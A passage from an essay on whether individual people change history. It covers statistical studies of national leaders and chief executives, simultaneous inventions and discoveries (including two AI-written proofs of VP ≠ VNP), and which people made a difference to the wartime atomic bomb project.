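In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate the contribution of each national leader since 1950. For the great majority, they could not tell whether it was positive or negative.

The difficulty is mostly that growth jumps about from year to year because of harvests, export prices and bad statistics. Education researchers have a similar problem when they use pupils' test scores to judge a teacher, and Easterly and Pennings adapted their solution. The idea is to discount each leader's record according to how much luck it probably contains:

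*estimated effect = ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)*

Both growth figures are relative to the region's growth in the same years. The weight γ is higher when the other leaders' record is a good guide to the country's own long-run trend. The weight ψ is the share of the remaining difference that probably comes from the leader:

*ψ = leader variance ÷ (leader variance + remaining country variance + yearly luck variance ÷ years in office)*

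Suppose a president governs for six of the fifty years on record, and seven other people govern for the rest. Growth beats the regional average by 4 points a year under her and by 1 point under the others. In their simulations, Easterly and Pennings used standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders, 1 for countries and 5 for yearly luck. With those figures γ is 0.53, which leaves a country variance of 0.47, and the rest follows:

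- ψ = 2.25 ÷ (2.25 + 0.47 + 25/6) ≈ 0.33
- estimated effect = 0.33 × (4 − 0.53) ≈ 1.1 points a year

Her estimated effect is roughly a quarter of her apparent success. The 95% range runs from about −1.3 to 3.5, so she may have been bad for growth. If yearly luck had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, the same record would give an estimate of about 2.7, with a range from 1.6 to 3.9, and we could be nearly certain that she had helped.

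Of 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete data, only 44 had an estimated effect on growth whose range excluded zero. The effect was positive for 26 of them and negative for 18. In the simulations, taking each leader's average growth at face value produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that all leaders were equally good. The best method's errors were only about 15% smaller than those from assuming that all leaders were equally good.

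Seretse Khama of Botswana comes first on the list, as his reputation would suggest, but Deng Xiaoping isn't on it, because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under most of the country's other leaders. The list does include Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, who succeeded Samora Machel after Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, one of Jones and Olken's most dramatic examples. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon both appear among the 18 worst leaders, partly because the method compares the United States with a Europe that was then growing very fast. Even a statistically clear estimate depends on the choice of comparison, and few historians would conclude that Eisenhower reduced American growth by more than a percentage point a year.

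Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to stand out. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the sample and 36% of the 44 who stood out. The quality of leaders seemed to vary more in other countries, but luck varied nearly twice as much there, so good and bad leaders were harder to spot. In the journal version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) used a more robust method to calculate the ranges and slightly softened their wording, saying leaders outside democracies were "not much more likely" to be identifiable.

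The two main results are compatible. A drug trial can show that a drug saves lives without showing which surviving patients would have died without it. Similarly, 57 deaths taken together can show that leaders differ, even if any one leader's record is too short and noisy to judge. Easterly and Pennings estimated a spread of leader quality of 1.3 points, close to the earlier figure of 1.5.

For democracies, Jones and Olken found no effect, whereas the later study estimated a spread of about 1 point. The later study covers more leaders but does not use random deaths to isolate their effect. It attributes to leaders anything that makes growth more similar within a term than across terms, so a four-year boom that happened to coincide with a four-year term would look like good leadership. Jones and Olken's study is better evidence that leaders have any effect at all, though the later one better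 shows how little a single leader's record reveals.

Rizio and Skali (2020) examined growth and political leaders from 1858 to 2010. They found autocrats with above-average growth only about as often as chance would predict, and autocrats with poor growth more often than chance would predict. This matters for anyone inclined to support an autocrat because the economy is booming.

### Leaders who want nuclear weapons

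The effect of a leader's beliefs should be easier to detect in decisions to start a nuclear weapons programme than in economic growth. Growth depends on thousands of decisions by other people, whereas starting a weapons programme is largely up to the head of government, who often decides in secret. Most theories of nuclear proliferation still focus on alliances, domestic institutions and threats from neighbours.

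In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argued that the decision to seek nuclear weapons depends on how leaders think of their nation. Those he calls oppositional nationalists, who combine fear of a foreign enemy with great pride in their own country, are likely to want the bomb. A leader with the fear but not the pride might be content with an ally's protection. Hymans studied leaders of Argentina, Australia, France and India in depth, but four countries are too few to show how common the pattern is.

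*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013, published in the Journal of Politics in 2015) tested a trait that is easier to count, whether a leader had taken part in a rebellion before coming to power. Fuhrmann and Horowitz expected former rebels to value independence highly, distrust allies' promises and be comfortable with risk. Their data covered 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000. Forty-one leaders in 16 countries had pursued nuclear weapons, and 29 of them were former rebels.

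In their model, with other conditions held at typical values, a former rebel has about a 25% chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, against 4% for any other leader. Both figures are somewhat high because they are for a leader who has not yet spent any time in office without a programme. The gap is smaller but still wide in the raw data for the 1980s, when former rebels were pursuing the bomb in 8.4% of their years in office and other leaders in 2.2% of theirs.

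Rebels don't come to power in random places. David Ben-Gurion had fought for Israel's independence, but Israel had hostile neighbours on every land border, and a prime minister with a quieter past might have wanted the bomb too. Fuhrmann and Horowitz allowed for recent civil wars, the way leaders took office and the type of government. They also compared leaders within the same country, which removes the effect of anything permanent about its position, and the association remained. This within-country comparison is a good check, but it uses only the few countries that ever pursued the bomb and can't account for threats that come and go. A war of independence, for example, may leave a country with both a rebel in office and a new enemy.

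The sample is also less varied than it looks. Fourteen of the 29 former rebels governed France or Yugoslavia, where leaders followed one another quickly and often inherited a programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz got similar results when they counted only the start of a programme and when they left out the French, but these tests leave only a handful of independent decisions. Rebel experience also doesn't explain the first bomb, since none of the American or British leaders on the list had been rebels.

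In one illustration, their model gives West Germany a 28% chance of a nuclear weapons programme in 1974 under Helmut Schmidt, who had never been a rebel, and 76% under a former rebel in otherwise identical conditions. But Schmidt's predecessor, Willy Brandt, had worked against the Nazi government underground and from exile, which makes him a former rebel on a broad definition. His government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. One exception doesn't refute a tendency, but it is a reason to treat the estimates with caution and to ask what kind of rebel a leader had been.

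### Company heads

Researchers have studied chief executives in a similar way. *Managing with Style* (2003), by Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, tracked top managers who moved between large American companies. The managers seemed to keep their habits. Those who had made many acquisitions or borrowed heavily at one company tended to do so at the next.

But a board that wants acquisitions will hire a person known for making them, so the plan may be the board's as much as the manager's. To avoid this problem, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce used a design close to Jones and Olken's. In 2013 they looked at companies whose chief executives had left for outside reasons, such as death or illness, and found no unusual changes in company policy afterwards. This suggests that a manager's style is partly something that boards select and could find in someone else.

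In a 2020 study of Danish companies, Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon looked at a milder shock, comparing firms' performance when the chief executive was in hospital with their performance at other times. Profitability and investment fell during long absences. The effect was larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and firms with younger chief executives. The illness of other senior managers had no similar effect.

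The hospital study is probably the best evidence that chief executives do something useful. It shows that a company needs someone in the job and that the other managers can't easily fill in, but not that the company needs that particular person, so the study is only weakly relevant to the replacement test.

Other researchers have tried to estimate how much of the variation in company performance is due to the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick reported that the chief executive's share rose substantially in the United States between 1950 and 2009. Markus Fitza argued that most of the "CEO effect" in such studies could be chance.

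A simple example illustrates his objection. If profits depended entirely on luck, with a fresh draw every year, and every chief executive served five years, their average profits would still differ because five draws don't cancel out perfectly. The variance of a five-year average is a fifth of the variance of a single year, so chief executives would appear to explain about 20% of the variation in profits even though they had no effect. The president in the earlier example lost most of her credit for the same reason.

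Quigley and Scott Graffin replied that they still found an effect well above chance when they used a model that allows for this kind of noise. Fitza answered that their model also counted luck as part of the executives' effect. The disagreement is partly about statistics and partly about how long luck lasts. If a popular product brings in money for six years, a method that treats those years as separate draws will overstate the effect of whoever was in charge. Fitza's criticism of the older estimates is sound, but it doesn't establish that the true effect is near zero.

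Most companies in these studies have ordinary boards and established products, so the results are at best a loose guide to founders who control their own companies, including some heads of AI companies.

### From averages to a single decision

An average is useful when little else is known about a leader. Someone who learns that a new autocrat governs without parties should expect a bigger change in policy than if a new prime minister had taken over from a colleague. But details about the particular leader soon become more useful than the average. The 25% figure for former rebels means that about three in four would not pursue nuclear weapons in that year, and an observer could learn more about which group a leader belongs to from a transcript of one cabinet meeting than from the whole data set.

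Averages are also a poor way to find rare decisions. If one democratic leader in fifty faces a very important choice that the successor would have made differently, a sample of 22 deaths has nearly a two in three chance of including no such leader. Even if it included one, the choice might not show up in the growth figures, because a decision to share a scientific secret or ban a type of experiment can matter enormously without changing national income within five years.

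Franklin Roosevelt, who died of a stroke in April 1945, is on Jones and Olken's list of 77 deaths, but he can't be among the 57 they analysed because their growth figures start in 1950. With complete data, they could have measured how the American economy fared under Harry Truman as millions of soldiers came home, but not whether Roosevelt would have used the atomic bomb that August. To judge that, a historian needs to know what Roosevelt had said about the bomb and how much remained undecided when Truman took over.

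## Inventions made by several people at once

A historian who applies the replacement test to a politician usually has to imagine the replacement. With inventions there is sometimes a real one, because a second person independently made the same thing. The telephone is an example of this simultaneous discovery. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of a similar device the same day. If Bell had stuck to teaching the deaf, telephones would probably have arrived soon anyway.

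Suppose A makes a discovery in March, and B, who has heard nothing of A's work, makes the same discovery in November. Without A, the discovery would have come in November at the latest, so A sped it up by at most eight months, and B did not speed it up at all. This holds only if B worked independently and would have carried on in the same way without A.

### Counting the repeats

Early in his career, the sociologist William Ogburn drew up a list of "great questions". According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, a short biography, one was whether great men influence change independently of social forces. In 1922 he and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They argued that every generation has plenty of able people and that knowledge and tools accumulate, so once all the parts of an invention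 exist, somebody will put them together. Floyd Allport's *Social Change* (1924) summarised the thesis by calling the existing culture the "mother of invention".

Robert Merton, also a sociologist, took up the subject again four decades later. By 1961 he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 repeated discoveries. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, and five or more in another 17. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He noted that this idea was itself a repeated discovery, made by Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

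Merton still thought great scientists were important. In the 1961 paper he found 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that 30 other scientists, between them, had also made. Kelvin was replaceable on each discovery, but no one person would have replaced him on all of them, and science might have moved a little more slowly without him.

### Neutrons in Paris and New York

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Some neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing fission, so each fission must release more than one on average. At the start of 1939, nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released.

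In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski put a neutron source in a tank of uranium solution and measured how many neutrons reached different distances. Far from the source, they found more neutrons than in a similar solution without uranium, and sent the result to the journal *Nature* on 8 March. At Columbia University in New York, Leo Szilard and Walter Zinn hit uranium with slow neutrons and detected fast ones, which must have come from fission. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia reached the same conclusion by another method. The *Physical Review* received both Columbia groups' letters on 16 March.

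The Paris and New York papers were eight days apart. In April the Paris group estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission, while the New York groups had estimated about two. Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov in Leningrad got between two and four that same month. The modern figure, for the kind of uranium that slow neutrons split, is about 2.4. So if any one of these physicists had been missing, the world would still have learned at about the same time that a chain reaction was plausible. This also limited what Szilard could achieve by urging his colleagues to keep their results secret, since he could hold back his own paper but not the French one.

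### Two groups in one department

The inventions in the DNA case were similarly close together, but the evidence that they were independent is much weaker. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Dale Kaiser's laboratory at Stanford, wrote an examination proposal for joining DNA from different sources. An enzyme would add a string of one chemical letter to the ends of one DNA molecule and a string of the matching letter to another, and the strings would stick together. Paul Berg's group was working towards the same method. David Jackson, Robert Symons and Berg published their result in October 1972. Lobban finished his thesis the same year and published with Kaiser in 1973.

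Both groups belonged to Stanford's biochemistry department, talked to each other and used the same enzymes, a speciality of the department's founder, Arthur Kornberg. If Berg had worked on something else, Lobban would probably still have joined DNA molecules within months. But without Kornberg's department, both groups might never have existed, and we could not tell this from the gap between their results.

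The two groups also made different molecules. Lobban tested the method by joining pieces of DNA from a single bacterial virus. Berg's group used SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and joined it to bacterial genes and to DNA from a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. That choice did much to start the worries that led to the pause on recombinant DNA. Others would have developed the method without Berg, but the worries might have come later or not at all.

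### Packet switching

Paul Baran and Donald Davies independently invented packet switching, which breaks a message into short blocks, each carrying its destination, so that many messages can share the same lines. A telephone call in the 1960s, by contrast, held a line open for as long as it lasted. Baran worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, and he wanted military communications to survive a nuclear attack. He described such a network in 1962 and published eleven volumes on it in 1964. Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had the idea in November 1965. Computers send data in bursts, and he wanted to avoid wasting a line held open between them. He heard of Baran's work only after giving a public lecture in March 1966.

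Baran and Davies are better evidence for the inference than the two Stanford groups, because they worked in different countries and for different purposes. They even chose the same block size, 1,024 bits. Davies's work came about three years after Baran's first paper. But neither man got the national network he proposed. AT&T, which ran the American long-distance lines, did not want to build Baran's, and the British Post Office did not take up Davies's plan. Packet switching still needed someone with a budget. Lawrence Roberts, who was planning ARPANET, learned of both plans at a conference in Tennessee in October 1967, when a colleague of Davies presented the British work.

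### Public keys, twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this need. In one version, the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second key that decrypts it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked this out first and kept it secret until 1997.

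| Step | Inside GCHQ | Outside GCHQ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that no shared secret is necessary | James Ellis, January 1970 | Ralph Merkle, autumn 1974; Whitfield Diffie, 1975 | Nearly five years |
| A method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | About three and a half years |
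| A method for agreeing on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | About two years |

In the third method, two people agree openly on a number *g* and a large prime. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by the prime. The other picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder for *gᵇ*. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret and again takes the remainder. Both get the remainder for *gᵃᵇ*, and an eavesdropper has no known quick way to calculate it. Williamson did not write up this version until August 1976, by which time he had come to doubt the whole approach.

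This is unusually clean evidence of independent invention, because GCHQ kept its papers secret and the Americans could not have read them. But the American discoveries were not all independent of each other. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman went looking for their method because they had read Diffie and Hellman. Without Diffie and Hellman, the public would have depended on Merkle, whose scheme was much less efficient and whose paper, first submitted in 1975, did not appear until 1978. GCHQ's earlier success would not have helped the public, because it was secret.

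### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, about four hours apart according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in the minus signs on some of the determinant's terms. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explained that computers can calculate the determinant quickly, and that Anthropic's proof rules out calculating the permanent comparably quickly by adding and multiplying. He called it, for now, the year's most important result in computational complexity.

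Scott Aaronson compared the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). For a table with *n* rows, a quick method needs at most about *nᶜ* steps, or exp(*c* log *n*), for some fixed *c*. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent takes at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) steps, and OpenAI proved that it takes at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))), where Ω means "at least some constant times". Both powers are greater than one, so both lower bounds eventually exceed the number of steps any quick method takes, and Anthropic's grows faster.

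The releases came four hours apart, but the gap between the discoveries may have been quite different. A company that has a proof may hurry to publish it when a rival does, as human researchers do. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Computational complexity* describes three computer scientists who rushed out a result in 2026 because of a rumoured AI proof of the Unique Games conjecture, another famous problem. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026), a reader's news item on a Czech website, calls the two proofs independent but offers no evidence. OpenAI's weaker bound is a modest sign that it did not simply copy Anthropic's paper. Independence can be contentious in this field. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported a dispute over the company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in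 which OpenAI denied any ties to other research.

Aaronson also thought that the two proofs used similar techniques, although Zhang reported differences at some key steps. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the programme that mathematicians had built to attack this question. The two systems may have reached a similar unexpected approach because it is the natural one, or because they learned from much the same published mathematics. Either way, if one company had kept its proof secret, the other proof would probably have become public soon. This kind of replacement is about as likely as it can be when a problem is famous and a computer can check the answer.

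### Discoveries made once

A list of repeated discoveries leaves out those that only one person made, so it cannot show how common repeats are. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) lists this among the critics' complaints. Merton's answer, given in 1961 and quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". When somebody publishes, he argued, others working towards the same discovery give up, and it looks like the work of one person. His best example is Henry Cavendish, who left much of his eighteenth-century work on electricity unpublished. He therefore discouraged nobody, and other people made the same discoveries.

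This is plausible for many cases, but as a general claim it is close to irrefutable. A discovery that two people make supports it, and so does a discovery that one person makes. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in 1963 that Merton's counts fit a much less fateful picture. Imagine a thousand people in an orchard, each reaching blindly for one of a thousand apples. The expected numbers are as follows:

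- nobody reaches for 368 of the apples
- one person reaches for each of another 368
- two people reach for 184, three for 61 and four for 15

Merton counted 179 cases with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. These figures are close to the model's predictions, though Price chose the number of possible discoveries in it. But the model predicts only about four cases with five or more discoverers, and Merton had 17, so some discoveries were evidently more likely to be made than others.

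In Price's orchard model, a person who gets an apple is the only one to reach for it 37% of the time. Without that person, the apple would stay on the tree at least until people reached again. The lists of simultaneous inventions are therefore compatible with more than a third of discoverers having made a discovery happen earlier, perhaps much earlier.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also depend on what counts as the same discovery. In 1959, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn looked at twelve people who had supposedly all discovered the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. Some had a general law, while others had a fact about steam engines or animal heat. Later physicists could see more clearly than the twelve themselves that these were the same discovery.

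### Shared beginnings

Co-discoverers usually start from the same earlier work, as the physicists in Paris, New York and Leningrad all started from fission. This makes each discoverer less important. Suppose a new instrument has an even chance of working, and that two laboratories each have a 0.8 chance of making a discovery if it works and none if it fails. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.48. With only one laboratory it is 0.40, so the second adds 0.08. If the laboratories had used separate instruments, each with an even chance of working, the second would have added 0.24. If nobody else would have built the shared instrument, its maker adds the whole 0.48.

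So a historian has to repeat the replacement test for earlier discoveries, which for fission means asking whether others would have found what Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did. In 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić in Paris had already found a product of irradiated uranium that behaved like lanthanum, a much lighter element, but they didn't realise that the nucleus had split. Somebody would probably have realised it before long. But a year's delay would have moved the neutron measurements from March 1939 to March 1940, when Britain and France were at war with Germany and might well have kept the results secret.

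Individuals can also affect Merton's second condition. A discovery becomes likely once enough people are looking for it, and those who pay for research can change that number. GCHQ had Ellis working on the cost of distributing keys because the armed forces wanted far more keys. A different manager might have given him other work.

### The same mathematics in two places

Even when an invention was nearly certain to arrive, people could still do very different things with it. GCHQ classified Cocks's method and found no practical use for it at the time. In the United States, Diffie and Hellman went further than the GCHQ papers by proposing digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. When *Scientific American* described the RSA method in August 1977, the MIT group offered its paper to anyone who sent a stamped, self-addressed envelope. Thousands of people wrote in, and by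 the time the fights over encryption policy began, the method was too widely known for any government to withdraw it.

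## Building the atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Physicists would soon have discovered that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, even if any one of them had been missing in 1939. A bomb was less certain, because it also required factories, a great deal of money and a government willing to risk both during a war. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on a bomb, but only the United States finished one before the war ended. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment". The experiment is rough because the countries differed in wealth, safety from bombing and supply of physicists, as well as in leadership.

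### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of fission. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but the Admiralty did nothing with it. When news of fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he wanted physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions before German officials took notice.

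On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that secrecy might become necessary, and said he would cable if there was an agreement. Two days later Enrico Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the physicists' papers and later interviews, the French received no cable for weeks, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

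Szilard's proposal reached Paris at the end of March. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, and would also send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. The journals would record the date each paper arrived, so that nobody lost credit, but would delay printing it. Niels Bohr, two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan, and Fermi reluctantly went along with his colleagues. Joliot refused. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission, and within days German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office about uranium.

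Joliot's refusal passes the action test, though it probably made a difference for only a few months. Weart thinks the scheme nearly succeeded, but that seems generous, because German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves, as the Leningrad group did that same April.

Joliot's decision does less well on the replacement test. He discussed it with his colleagues, and most heads of a competing laboratory would have shared their reasons. The French doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and they wanted money for work on nuclear power, which would be harder to get if someone else published first. They had also heard of an American news report that seemed to reveal much the same result. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but so did Fermi. Weart adds that the French might have taken the plan more seriously from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American than from two refugees on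 the edge of the Columbia group, but the prominent physicists were not the ones who were worried.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one explaining how a reactor could make the element later called plutonium, which turned out to be the cheaper route to a bomb. In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection, published the first step of that process anyway. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit, a friend of Szilard's, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he had stopped all sensitive publication in the United States, with no help from the government. France was collapsing at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed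 the plan six months earlier. So the war made censorship acceptable, but Szilard and Breit had a plan ready when it did.

### The graphite measurement

Of the results that physicists withheld, the one most likely to have affected the war was about graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which made graphite suitable. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard.

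German physicists later made their own measurement of how much carbon absorbs neutrons, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water. Their main source was a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists printed an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. In 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle worked out that impurities had spoiled the earlier German measurement, but army officials seem to have decided that pure enough graphite would be too expensive.

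In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published Katja Grace's case study of Szilard. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the finding as "at best limited or ambiguous success". That seems a fair judgement of his effect on the German bomb project. Szilard does better on the persistence test, because his and Breit's arrangements grew by stages into the official secrecy of the Manhattan Project, much of which outlasted the war.

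### The Einstein letter

Szilard also wanted the American government to pay for research. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939, and the economist Alexander Sachs took it to the White House in October. Roosevelt set up a Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. According to the US Department of Energy, the committee made its first grant in February 1940, giving $6,000 to Columbia. By Ord's figures, the American programme spent about $15 million before Leslie Groves took over in September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the next three years, about 120 times as much.

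The Nuclear Museum, which runs a history site on the Manhattan Project, calls the letter "vital". Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, disagrees. He told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that the date of the bomb would hardly have changed without the letter. He said Roosevelt would have heard about fission anyway, the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into it, and another part of the government would probably have formed a similar committee by 1940. By 1941 the committee's work had led officials to think reactors were feasible but a bomb was probably too difficult to build in time for the war. Wellerstein allows that the committee may have kept some physicists working on uranium who would otherwise have moved to other war work.

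His argument is convincing, because so little happened between the letter and the autumn of 1941. The letter may even have done some harm by putting the subject in Briggs's hands. SHiPS Education's *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a teaching resource, describes him as a patient administrator near retirement who felt no urgency. But the engineer Vannevar Bush, who became responsible for Briggs's committee in June 1940, left him in charge for more than a year. Ord lists both men among those who held the programme back. They had an excuse, because nobody in America had yet shown that a bomb could be small.

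### The British calculation

In 1939 Francis Perrin in Paris estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons inside a casing that reflected neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried that much. Uranium-235, the rare isotope that slow neutrons split, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Germany working in Birmingham, calculated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a chain reaction using fast neutrons. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms (110 pounds), which an aircraft could still carry.

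Their memorandum led to a government committee codenamed MAUD. In its July 1941 report, the committee judged a bomb feasible with about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 and estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much. An accurate estimate would have made it much harder to win support for the project.

This insight was less inevitable than the neutron measurements of 1939. Ord reports that the Americans overlooked fast neutrons for two years, that the Germans probably never considered a bomb using them, and that only the Soviet physicists definitely reached the same insight. Frisch and Peierls therefore do well on the replacement test when compared with physicists in other countries. They do less well within Britain, because James Chadwick's laboratory in Liverpool was already investigating fast neutrons and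 might have reached the same conclusion within months.

Briggs received the British report and filed it away. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence about the results, and Lawrence took up the cause in Washington. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) considers the British push the real turning point and doubts that the United States would otherwise have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. But Charles Lauritsen, an American physicist who had attended a MAUD meeting in July, had already told Bush what the British thought, so without Oliphant the Americans might have lost weeks or a few months.

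### Bush and Roosevelt

On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, as the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes. Roosevelt told him to speed up the research and to come back before building anything. Bush had already appointed the new programme chiefs, including Lawrence, by the time Roosevelt sent written approval in January 1942.

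If Roosevelt had refused, the work would have stopped, at least for a while, so his approval passes the action test. But Wallace, his likely replacement, also attended the meeting. Wallace had been a plant breeder, was comfortable with science and had known about the uranium research since July. Wendell Willkie, whom Roosevelt had beaten in 1940, also favoured helping Britain against Germany. Two months after the meeting, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and after that hardly any president would have turned down a weapon that his advisers thought feasible.

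There is a stronger case that Bush personally made a difference. Wellerstein thinks he was probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started, because only he had both the power and the will to turn a small research programme into an industrial one. Some of that power came with his job, and James Conant, his deputy, would have inherited it. Conant had doubted the bomb, but much the same people persuaded both men in the same few months. If Bush had been replaced in 1940, before he proposed the research agency he ran and talked Roosevelt into creating it, the loss would have been larger, because the job itself might never have existed.

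### Whether anyone could have replaced Groves

Groves took charge in September 1942. His biographer, Robert Norris, calls him "the Manhattan Project's indispensable man", and Ord describes his appointment as a major turning point.

The evidence for Groves's influence is unusually direct because he replaced Colonel James Marshall, who had run the Army's side of the project since June. Marshall had put off buying the Tennessee site for the uranium plants and had accepted a mediocre priority rating for scarce materials. Within days of his appointment, Groves started the purchase and obtained the highest rating. His deputy bought 1,200 tons of rich uranium ore stored in a New York warehouse.

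This shows that Groves was better than Marshall, which isn't quite the replacement test, because Bush had already lost patience with Marshall and wanted General Wilhelm Styer, a senior supply officer, to run the project. Styer would also have had more authority than Marshall. Groves also inherited some of the most important choices. In May 1942 the programme's scientific leaders had recommended pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once, so that a failure in one would not stop the others.

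Groves's choice of J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos was more personal. Oppenheimer had no Nobel Prize, had never run anything large and had many communist friends. Security officers objected, and Groves overruled them. Another general would probably have picked somebody else. Nobody knows how much slower the laboratory would then have been, but a delay would mostly have affected the plutonium bomb, whose core had to be squeezed by a carefully shaped implosion. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a much simpler design, and its timing depended mainly on the plants in Tennessee.

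### A few months either way

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. A slightly faster project would have produced a bomb while Germany was still fighting, and a slightly slower one might not have produced a bomb before the war ended.

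Groves took charge 34 months before the test. If someone else had run the project and taken 10% longer, the test would have slipped by about three and a half months, to the end of October. American troops planned to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November.

It is hard to say whether Japan would still have been fighting by then. The bombs helped bring about its surrender, so historians can't assume the date would have stayed the same. The Soviet Union also attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on 9 August, having promised its allies to join the war against Japan within about three months of Germany's defeat. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November even without the bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. Many historians find this too confident, since Japan's leaders were still divided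 after Nagasaki.

Suppose that a replacement for Groves had a 40% chance of being at least three and a half months slower, and that Japan had a 50% chance of surrendering before a bomb that late was ready. Then there was a 20% chance that Groves's appointment decided whether anyone used an atomic bomb in the war. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an ordinary difference in competence can have a large effect when a deadline is near. The same delay would hardly have changed when nuclear weapons arrived, because the United States would still have had one by early 1946, years before any other country.

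### Why the other countries didn't finish

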